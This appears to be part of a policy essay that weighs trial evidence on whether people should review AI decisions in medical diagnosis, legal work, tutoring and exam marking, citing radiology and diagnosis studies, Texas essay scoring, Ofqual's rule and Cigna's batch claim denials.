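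The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a measure of how well a reader separates sick patients from healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Perfectly combining its prediction with a radiologist's own reading would have scored 0.88, so collaboration could have been more accurate than the AI alone. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them and they took 4% longer, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve.

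Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they ruled out a condition with high confidence, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from it, so that mistake cannot explain the harm. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks an abnormality is 70% likely, and the AI, going by the same shadow, also gives 70%. The AI's figure adds almost nothing, so the radiologist should stay near 70%. If the chance of an abnormality was 50% beforehand, treating the AI's figure as separate evidence would push the estimate to 84%.

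Because of mistakes like these, the best policy rarely paired a radiologist with the AI. It would pair them for many more patients if radiologists could learn to combine their own judgement with the AI's output properly. The radiologists had studied fifty examples of that output before starting, so a short introduction is evidently not enough to teach this.

The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. This is the experiment's best argument for keeping a person involved, but the advantage may not last. The AI lacked the history because hospital records are hard to obtain for training. Language models can now read a patient's notes alongside the image.

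### Written cases

Language models have done best against doctors on written cases, where someone has already gathered the facts. In the main randomised trial, which Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same six cases to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. They also gave it five cases about managing a patient's care, which doctors had answered in another study. The table shows median scores.

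| Who answered | Six diagnostic cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 86% |

Doctors using GPT-4 did not match its advantage in diagnosis, and this result weakens the case for mandatory approval more than any other. On management, GPT-4 helped doctors a little, but doctors using it did no better than GPT-4 alone. The jump to 86% with o1-preview shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date. These doctors did not have o1-preview, so we can't tell from the last row how well a doctor would do with a model that strong. The numbers of cases are also very small, and o1-preview's lead over doctors with GPT-4 on the diagnostic cases was not statistically significant.

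Some comparisons between AI and doctors put the doctors at a disadvantage. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Microsoft-affiliated study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search the web or consult a colleague, as they would have done in a difficult case.

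The emergency-department experiment in Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' paper is more persuasive because it used the unedited records of 79 real patients in Boston. The model o1 and two experienced doctors each proposed diagnoses at three points in each case, using the records available at the time. Two other doctors, who did not know which answers came from the AI, judged whether each set of diagnoses included the right one or something very close.

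| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 52 of 79 | 43 | 38 |
| After an emergency doctor's assessment | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 63 | 60 | 54 |

The model's lead over the better doctor fell from nine patients to three as more information became available. *Science* published the study in April 2026 with slightly different triage figures of 67% for o1 and roughly 50–55% for the doctors, according to *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026). Two doctors are too few to represent the profession, but the result is consistent with those from the written cases, and newer models have presumably widened the gap.

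Nobody in this experiment treated a patient based on the AI's answer. A nurse or doctor had already questioned and examined the patient and recorded what seemed important, so the AI relied on human judgement even when it worked "alone". The doctors it outperformed were also working from a file and could not question or examine the patient themselves. Brodeur and his co-authors point out that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first and where the patient should go, and that a correct diagnosis is only part of this.

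### Real patients

AI systems face a harder test when they have to gather information themselves. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients at a Boston clinic who used AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor.

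AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and had it among the first three in 75%. Independent doctors who did not know the source rated the overall quality of AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as that of the clinic doctors', but rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

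The study roughly compared AI alone with doctors aided by AI, and found no clear difference between them in diagnosis. The clinic doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, and could then examine the patient. Doctors who could have read AMIE's suggestions also helped write the later charts, which may have made its diagnoses look more accurate.

A physician watched every chat by video link, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. None of the 100 chats needed stopping, though by the rule of three the true rate of chats that need stopping could be as high as 3%. The physician also corrected any errors with the patient straight after the chat, so AMIE could have made mistakes in chats that were not stopped. The study left out some of the patients for whom an unsupervised mistake would matter most, because the clinic had already screened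 out emergencies and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

The largest of these studies with real patients was in Kenya, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes and plans. The model cost about four cents a patient. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data were consistent with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

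*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to clinics in the same network, had much more promising results. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the AI. The randomised trial also found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians with the AI. Either these improvements did not affect the health of patients, most of whom would have recovered anyway, or the effect was too small to detect in a trial of 9,691 patients. Studies that grade written plans may therefore overstate the health benefits of AI, whether it is used alone or with a clinician.

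The Kenyan trial also provides rare evidence of how clinicians respond to good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious kind of alert, and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their response justified in only 284. These counts imply at least 439 cases in which clinicians set aside some or all of a sound recommendation without good reason.

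These aren't quite false overrides, because the AI was commenting on a plan the clinician had already made. But they suggest that the 1% false-override rate in the previous section's worked example could be far too low for some settings. The trial had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether patients would have done better if the software's advice had taken effect automatically, with people still listening to patients' chests and giving the injections.

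### Which cases need a clinician

The evidence for requiring a clinician on each case is weakest for screening images. The question is narrow, the AI sees most of what the radiologist sees, and follow-up reveals many of the errors. The Spanish results support letting AI clear low-risk scans while people read the rest, plus a random sample of the cleared scans to catch what the AI misses. California's AB 1979 would probably forbid this when it takes effect in January 2027, because a system that reports a scan as normal with no radiologist involved seems to be performing a licensed function independently. A legislature that wanted to allow this arrangement would need an exception, which it could limit to systems that had passed a trial of this kind.

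Some procedures cannot be done without a clinician, so a rule requiring one would change little. In colonoscopy, for example, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel while software highlights possible growths. Vaccaro and colleagues associate this kind of division of labour with better results. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. Margondai and colleagues cite another randomised trial that found no benefit.

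Diagnosis from a written record is harder to regulate well. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone, which counts against a rule that requires a doctor to approve the AI's diagnosis and lets the doctor change it freely. But a clinician had to take the history and examine the patient to produce that record. A better rule might require a clinician to gather the information and decide on treatment with the patient, and require a second look when the clinician and the AI disagree about the diagnosis. Clinicians could record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's to keep the two opinions separate, though none of these trials tested such a rule.

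The case for requiring a clinician in treatment decisions rests mostly on how little is known about AI making them alone. AMIE's treatment plans were less practical than the doctors', and neither AMIE nor the Kenyan software treated anyone by itself. Utah's pilots could eventually supply evidence, but agreement between doctors and software does not show how patients fare. To learn that, a regulator would have to randomly assign some patients to AI decisions that nobody reviews beforehand and compare their health with that of patients whose cases a clinician checks.

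Detecting a small rise in treatment failures would take a large trial, at least where serious failures are rare. If treatment fails for 2% of reviewed patients, as in Kenya, a trial would need about 14,000 patients in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%, and more if each clinic or clinician treats many of them. A trial on that scale is feasible, since the Kenyan researchers enrolled nearly 10,000 patients at 16 clinics in under three months. Utah, by comparison, lets doctors stop checking most of Doctronic's renewals after 1,250 patients.

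## Evidence from legal work, tutoring and exam marking

In medicine, a later scan or a patient's recovery often shows who was right. A legal memo or a school essay has no such test, so researchers usually ask experts to grade the work, and the experts may disagree.

### Law students with AI

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and the graders did not know who had used it. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly, and the weakest students gained most.

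Schwarcz then helped run a larger trial of two newer tools. In it, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (Michigan Law, 2025). They did two tasks unaided, two with o1-preview (the OpenAI reasoning model from the diagnostic cases) and two with Vincent, a product that looks up legal sources before it answers. Both tools improved quality and speed. According to *AI-Powered Lawyering*, productivity (quality relative to time spent) rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material. Students using Vincent produced about as much invented material as students without AI.

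Looking up sources doesn't remove the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that similar research tools, sold to lawyers by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions when nobody checked the output. These tools are now two generations old, but one kind of error they made is still hard to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking such a tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity and getting a plausible answer that cited a real case which did not support it. A lawyer who only confirmed that the case existed would have missed this error, though that check is enough to avoid most court sanctions for invented citations.

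A reviewer also has to know enough law to disagree with the software, and a student who always starts with AI might never learn it. Four Minnesota law professors, including Schwarcz, tested this in 2026 with about 100 second- and third-year students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it in the early stages did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. This result is reassuring for a single piece of work, but it is little evidence about lawyers who have relied on AI for ten years.

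### Lawyers, AI and the two together

The trials above mostly show augmentation, since they compared students who had AI with students who did not. In October 2025, the testing firm Vals AI published a benchmark that compared lawyers with AI working alone. On about 200 legal research questions, the lawyers scored 69% overall and four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Somebody had already turned each client's problem into a clear question, much as a doctor had already written up the patient in the medical cases.

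*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful legal study for a rule-maker because it scored people alone, AI alone and the two together on real court files. If a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court only has to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in about 6% of debt cases. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each file, checking more than a dozen requirements.

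The researchers audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% needed an amended filing before judgment. People at the court already review requests for judgment, but they approve nearly all of them. In one sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

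In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The assistant judged whether each requirement was met and linked its answer to highlighted passages in the original file. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the right answer.

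| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, contrary to the average pattern in the meta-analyses, but Worledge and colleagues note that the difference is not statistically significant. Students worked 26% faster with the assistant, taking about 37 seconds per requirement, or a little over four minutes per case. Taking the rounded figures at face value, their review added about one correct answer per 14 cases beyond what the AI got right alone, so each extra correct answer took roughly an hour of a student's time.

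An hour may be worth spending on a question that decides whether a creditor can take part of someone's wages, but not on one about a missing address. The students wrongly rejected 18% of the cases that had no serious defect when they worked without AI and 9% when they used it, so the 1% false-override rate in the earlier worked example looks low here too.

Part of the gain may come from how the assistant presented its answers. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which software that highlighted relevant passages in complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the same complaints improved neither speed nor quality. Readers can check a highlighted passage in seconds, but they have to read the document to check a summary.

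### Advice to people without lawyers

When a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction, nobody reviews the answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that benchmarks overstate how well AI serves lay users, because lawyers write the test questions, while lay users leave out facts, use the wrong terms and repeat popular misconceptions. The main risk it describes is that the model builds its answer on a user's mistaken premise. For example, a tenant who wrongly believes that every eviction needs 60 days' notice may get a fluent letter that relies on that belief.

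The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The error rates used to support it, from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, come from a 2024 study that asked models about federal court cases, and today's models are much better. The right experiment would take people who have real disputes and no lawyer, let some of them use a current chatbot, and follow their cases to the end.

### Tutors who use AI

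Tutoring trials have measured whether pupils learn more, which is a better measure than a grader's opinion of a tutor's work. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a trial in which about 900 human tutors taught some 1,800 American pupils through online chat. Half of the tutors could ask an AI for suggestions on what to say next. They could use, edit or ignore these, so no suggestion reached a pupil unless a tutor chose to send it.

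Pupils whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson, and the gain was about 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. But the researchers roughly projected that over a full year, pupils' end-of-year test scores would rise by only 0.024 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point on a test with a standard deviation of 10. The tool is still worth buying, mostly because it costs only about $20 per tutor per year. The trial had no arm in which the AI taught alone, so it can't show what the tutors added.

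*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the British education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the platform offered a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor approved or rewrote each message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

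| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | AI with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually fixed the misunderstanding | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic correct | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most, because the pupil answered that question without help. The AI outperformed human tutors by 5.5 points there, but the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Google and Eedi also have a commercial interest in the result.

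The tutors approved 74.4% of the AI's 3,617 messages unchanged, or 76.4% if one counts edits of one or two characters, which nearly always removed or changed an emoji. When they later went back over the messages they had altered, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. That is about one error in 720 messages. If approving a message took 20 seconds, a tutor would spend four hours for each factual error caught. (The tutors looked again only at messages they had changed, so any error they approved is missing from the count.)

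Most of the tutors' corrections concerned pace or tone rather than facts. About 44% changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. These pace edits affected roughly one message in nine. About a fifth of corrections adjusted the tone. Tutors may add something valuable by noticing that a child is fed up, but this trial cannot measure that benefit because no pupils received LearnLM's messages unedited.

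### Tutoring without supervision

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a Turkish high school, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 for maths practice with nearly a thousand pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. They had apparently used the chatbot to get answers. A second version, which gave hints prepared by teachers and avoided stating the solution, raised practice scores by 127%. It did not significantly harm exam results, but it did not improve them either.

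Unsupervised tutoring has also worked well. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in an interactive class. The students learned more than twice as much from the AI, in less time. The instructors had written the AI's step-by-step solutions beforehand. However, the students were motivated undergraduates, and because they were tested straight after the lesson, the study did not measure what they remembered a year later.

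In both of the successful unsupervised designs, the human judgement came at the start, when teachers decided what the AI should and shouldn't reveal. This takes the same amount of work whether ten pupils or a million use the tutor. Rules like California's, which require a qualified instructor of record for each college course, do not require anyone to do this work.

### How Texas marks essays

Texas uses selective review on a very large scale. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has marked the written answers in the state's English-language tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* sets out how the state then picks responses for people to mark:

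- about 10% at random, to check the engine and retrain it during the test period
- those with unusual features, such as vocabulary the engine has not seen
- those in which the engine has least confidence, often because they fall between two marks

The human marker does not see the engine's mark, and the human mark is final. Essays of fewer than nine words get zero automatically, and no person reads them. In spring 2024, people marked 28% of about 9.7 million reading and writing responses, and the engine alone marked the rest. The state still has people mark every response on its Spanish tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

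The engine, which is not a chatbot, learns to imitate human marks from about 3,000 marked examples for each question. State officials stress that it does not learn from one pupil's answer to the next. They estimate that marking everything by hand would cost an extra $15–20 million a year. The Austin Chronicle reports that the actual net saving from 2023 to 2024 was about $9.8 million, with almost 10,000 fewer markers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported a much smaller fall, from about 6,000 markers to under 2,000, so the two counts must measure different things.

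$9.8 million comes to $1.40 for each of the roughly 7 million responses that only the engine marked, and less if other subjects are counted. If having people read all of those responses improved one mark in 200, each improvement would cost about $280.

### Disputed marks in Texas

Texas school districts can ask for a person to re-mark a state test. They pay $50 if the mark stays the same and nothing if it rises, and the state never lowers a mark on review. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that districts asked for 64,489 reading re-marks in spring 2026, three times as many as the year before, and that more than 13,300 scores went up. The state changed the marks on fewer than 0.5% of all written reading answers.

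Relative to the number marked, human marks were later raised more often than the engine's, although critics blame the engine. People had given 42% of the marks that rose but had marked only a little over a quarter of all responses. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people get the borderline and unusual answers. When a Texas appeal court ruled for the state in July 2025, its chief justice observed that a second mark shows whether the engine and a person agree, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

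Some results are harder to explain by ordinary disagreement. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (News-Journal, 2025) reports that Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025 and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up, against 28% for all grades at that stage. Districts choose the essays they think the state has undermarked, which inflates both figures but doesn't explain why third grade stood out. A fault in how the engine or the original markers handled that year's third-grade essay seems more likely.

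Texas has since added another reason for human review. From 2027–28, state law requires automatic human re-marking of essays when a pupil is one point short of the next performance level, and the state began doing this in December 2025 (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). This spends the money on cases where a single mark can change a pupil's classes or a school's rating, and a school with five failing years in a row risks a state takeover. In Northside, a district in San Antonio, the policy affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). The rule helps only pupils below a performance threshold, so a pupil whom the engine wrongly lifted over it keeps the higher mark, and the school's rating benefits.

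The largest correction of 2026 involved answers of a word or phrase, which the state had marked by fixed rules, not with the essay engine. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 pupils gained credit after experts rechecked these answers. An official gave the example of a pupil who typed "ferst" for "first".

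### A fault in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has people re-read 10% of the computer-marked essays in grades 3 to 8, while a person and a computer both mark every grade 10 essay (Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*). In 2025 a technical fault produced wrong marks for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The state learned of the fault after a Lowell teacher compared pupils' essays with their preliminary marks in July. One essay had scored zero out of seven, and the district's assistant superintendent gave it six on re-marking (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025).

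If the fault struck at random, the 10% sample of essays that people re-read should have included about 140 of the wrong marks. Either the sample missed them or, perhaps more likely, markers corrected individual essays and no one asked why the computer had been so far out. The teacher did better because she knew the child. In this case, the state's practice of releasing preliminary marks and allowing time to dispute them helped more than the 10% sample.

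### Ofqual's rule in England

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, does not allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work in the qualifications it oversees. It told exam boards this in September 2023 and repeated it in a policy paper (Ofqual, 2024). The rule follows from Ofqual's existing definition of an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements about a learner's attainment (quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*). Ofqual revised its policy on 16 July 2026, but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

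In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) says that using AI as the primary marker would also break the rules. Texas's system would presumably break them too, since nobody reads most of the essays. Exam boards may still use AI to check human marking or train markers.

Accuracy is part of the reason for requiring human judgement in exam marking. Ofqual (2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". In a Cambridge-led test, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini matched lecturers' grades on only 35–65% of 761 psychology essays from three British universities, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал (*ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*). Lecturers also disagree with each other, so agreement with their grades is a weak test of accuracy. The pattern of errors is more informative. The models marked weak essays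 too high and strong ones too low, and they were least accurate at the boundaries between grades.

Williamson's other reasons would still apply to a much better model. A student who disputes a grade deserves an explanation, and a large language model cannot reliably explain how it reached a mark. Marks from older engines that score listed features of an essay can be explained, at least to an expert. Someone has to be accountable for the result. If people stop marking, the country may lose the expertise it needs to set standards and check the machines. Pupils and teachers may start writing for the software, and examiners may set only the questions it marks well. A qualification has value because employers and universities trust it, and many students in the Cambridge-led project said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work.

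The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues, on behalf of the testing industry, that human markers tire and their standards drift, which is why exam boards already use second marking and statistical checks. It cites a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time and sent doubtful answers to people. This is a good argument about accuracy and makes a Texas-style system look reasonable. But it doesn't address the loss of expertise, which selective review would speed up because fewer experienced markers would remain to judge the hard essays if people read fewer of them.

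### Who else would notice the error

A reviewer is worth less when someone else would catch the mistakes before they do harm. In the earlier example, a $20 review prevented $41 of harm when the AI was wrong in 5% of cases. If an opponent or client would catch 80% of errors, including the reviewer's, in time anyway, the same review prevents only $8.20 of harm, which is less than it costs.

In contested cases, the other side checks the court papers at its own expense. In a default judgment, the defendant is absent, so the court is the only check. Contracts and wills fall between these cases at first, but their errors become harder to correct over time. A badly drafted will may look fine until the client has died and can't correct it. Requiring a lawyer to read the document is therefore more useful for a will than for a brief, although the requirement is harder to enforce for wills.

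In tutoring, a wrong fact is usually minor and easy to see, and having someone approve every message is an inefficient way to find it. The greater danger is that pupils learn less even when each answer is correct, as could have happened in the Turkish school. A reviewer checking each message for mistakes might approve them all. A school that buys an AI tutor would learn more by testing pupils without it every term, and a public funder could make those tests a condition of payment.

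Wrong exam marks may never be corrected. Pupils seldom see a marker's reasoning, and a principal in Dallas doubted that parents at his mostly low-income school would risk $50 on a second opinion. Appeals therefore find marking errors for pupils whose schools have the staff to look for them. Requiring a person to read a random sample of essays would also cover pupils at other schools, and costs only about $1.40 per essay. To be worth the money, the rule must also require someone to look for a cause that may have affected other essays whenever the second mark is far from the first.

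## Why required review can fail, and how rules try to make it real

Even when a law requires a qualified person to decide every case, most cases can go unread. The best-documented example is the American health insurer Cigna.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx, which checked whether the diagnosis on each bill was one that Cigna thought justified the test or treatment. If it was not, the claim went into a batch for refusal, and a company doctor signed the batch electronically without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said fifty refusals took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

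Having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor review it before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. Many bills were no larger than that, so Cigna used to pay them without review. In 2014, it considered adding a test of nerve function to the PxDx list and estimated that this would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A careful review would have cost more than that. Requiring a doctor's review had therefore protected patients by making small refusals unprofitable. Batch signing removed that protection, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

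Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews came after treatment, nobody went without care.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, using PxDx. Drozd held that the plans' plain wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached the same conclusion about a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional refuse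 care as medically unnecessary. In his view, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified specific plan terms that entitled them to payment. In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied any violation and disputed that PxDx is an "algorithm". Two named plaintiffs remain, and on 30 October 2026 they asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Under the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), written arguments on that request run until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027, more than four years after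 the suit began.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Cigna's doctors had almost no time, but reviewers also miss errors when they have plenty. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong. When a suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Experience reduced automation bias but left much of it in place, and a law that requires only a licensed reviewer gives both groups' signatures equal weight.

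The effect of time pressure is less clear. Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and then with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The number of software reminders clinicians receive may matter more. In a 2017 study of the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each extra reminder during a visit. The study was observational, so busier visits may partly explain the drop.

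Employers can also discourage careful review through the targets they set. The evidence comes from leaked documents, because few companies would let researchers vary such targets at random. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, forecasts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target presumably applied to averages, so one long stay could offset a short one, but an employee who often sided with the patient's doctor would still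 have missed it. UnitedHealth has said it does not use the forecasts to make coverage decisions.

A reviewer may also lack the information needed to disagree. Someone who has only the software's inputs can repeat its reasoning but cannot spot what those inputs left out. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims they refused did not even show the patient's race or gender. Radiologists who read Stanford chest X-rays made smaller errors when they could see the patient's clinical history.

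Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. As an AI system improves, its reviewers will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, although they may also wrongly override it less often. The catch rate in the cost formula depends on how common errors are, and an experiment with many planted errors will tend to overstate it.

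### Loss of skill

Using AI may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced software that highlights possible growths, as part of a trial in which the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the software. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth, or adenoma, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The data are consistent with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

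Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including those done with AI, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they found without it in the first. Since the software usually raises detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions were different. The study also could not show whether the loss would grow over several years, or whether a few weeks of unaided work would reverse it.

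If the finding holds up, it is a serious problem for any rule that relies on a skilled reviewer. The law would require doctors to catch what the AI misses, while using the AI every day made them worse at it. Doctors who trained with the software from the start might never acquire the skill. If the AI then broke down or went wrong after an update, patients would depend on doctors whose reviewing skills were weak.

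Regular unaided practice is the obvious remedy, and aviation has similar rules. American airline pilots, for example, must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In medicine, unaided practice would harm some patients, since doctors usually find fewer adenomas without the software. A hospital could limit the harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, though it is unclear how much skill this would preserve.

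### Green's objection

Ben Green, who counted more than forty oversight policies, argued in 2022 that such policies can be worse than useless, because people mostly cannot do the oversight required of them and the policies still make bad software look acceptable. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can use an official's sign-off to defend a faulty system it could not otherwise defend, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Michigan's fraud program fits this criticism, because a large share of its fraud findings were wrong even when a person had reviewed them.

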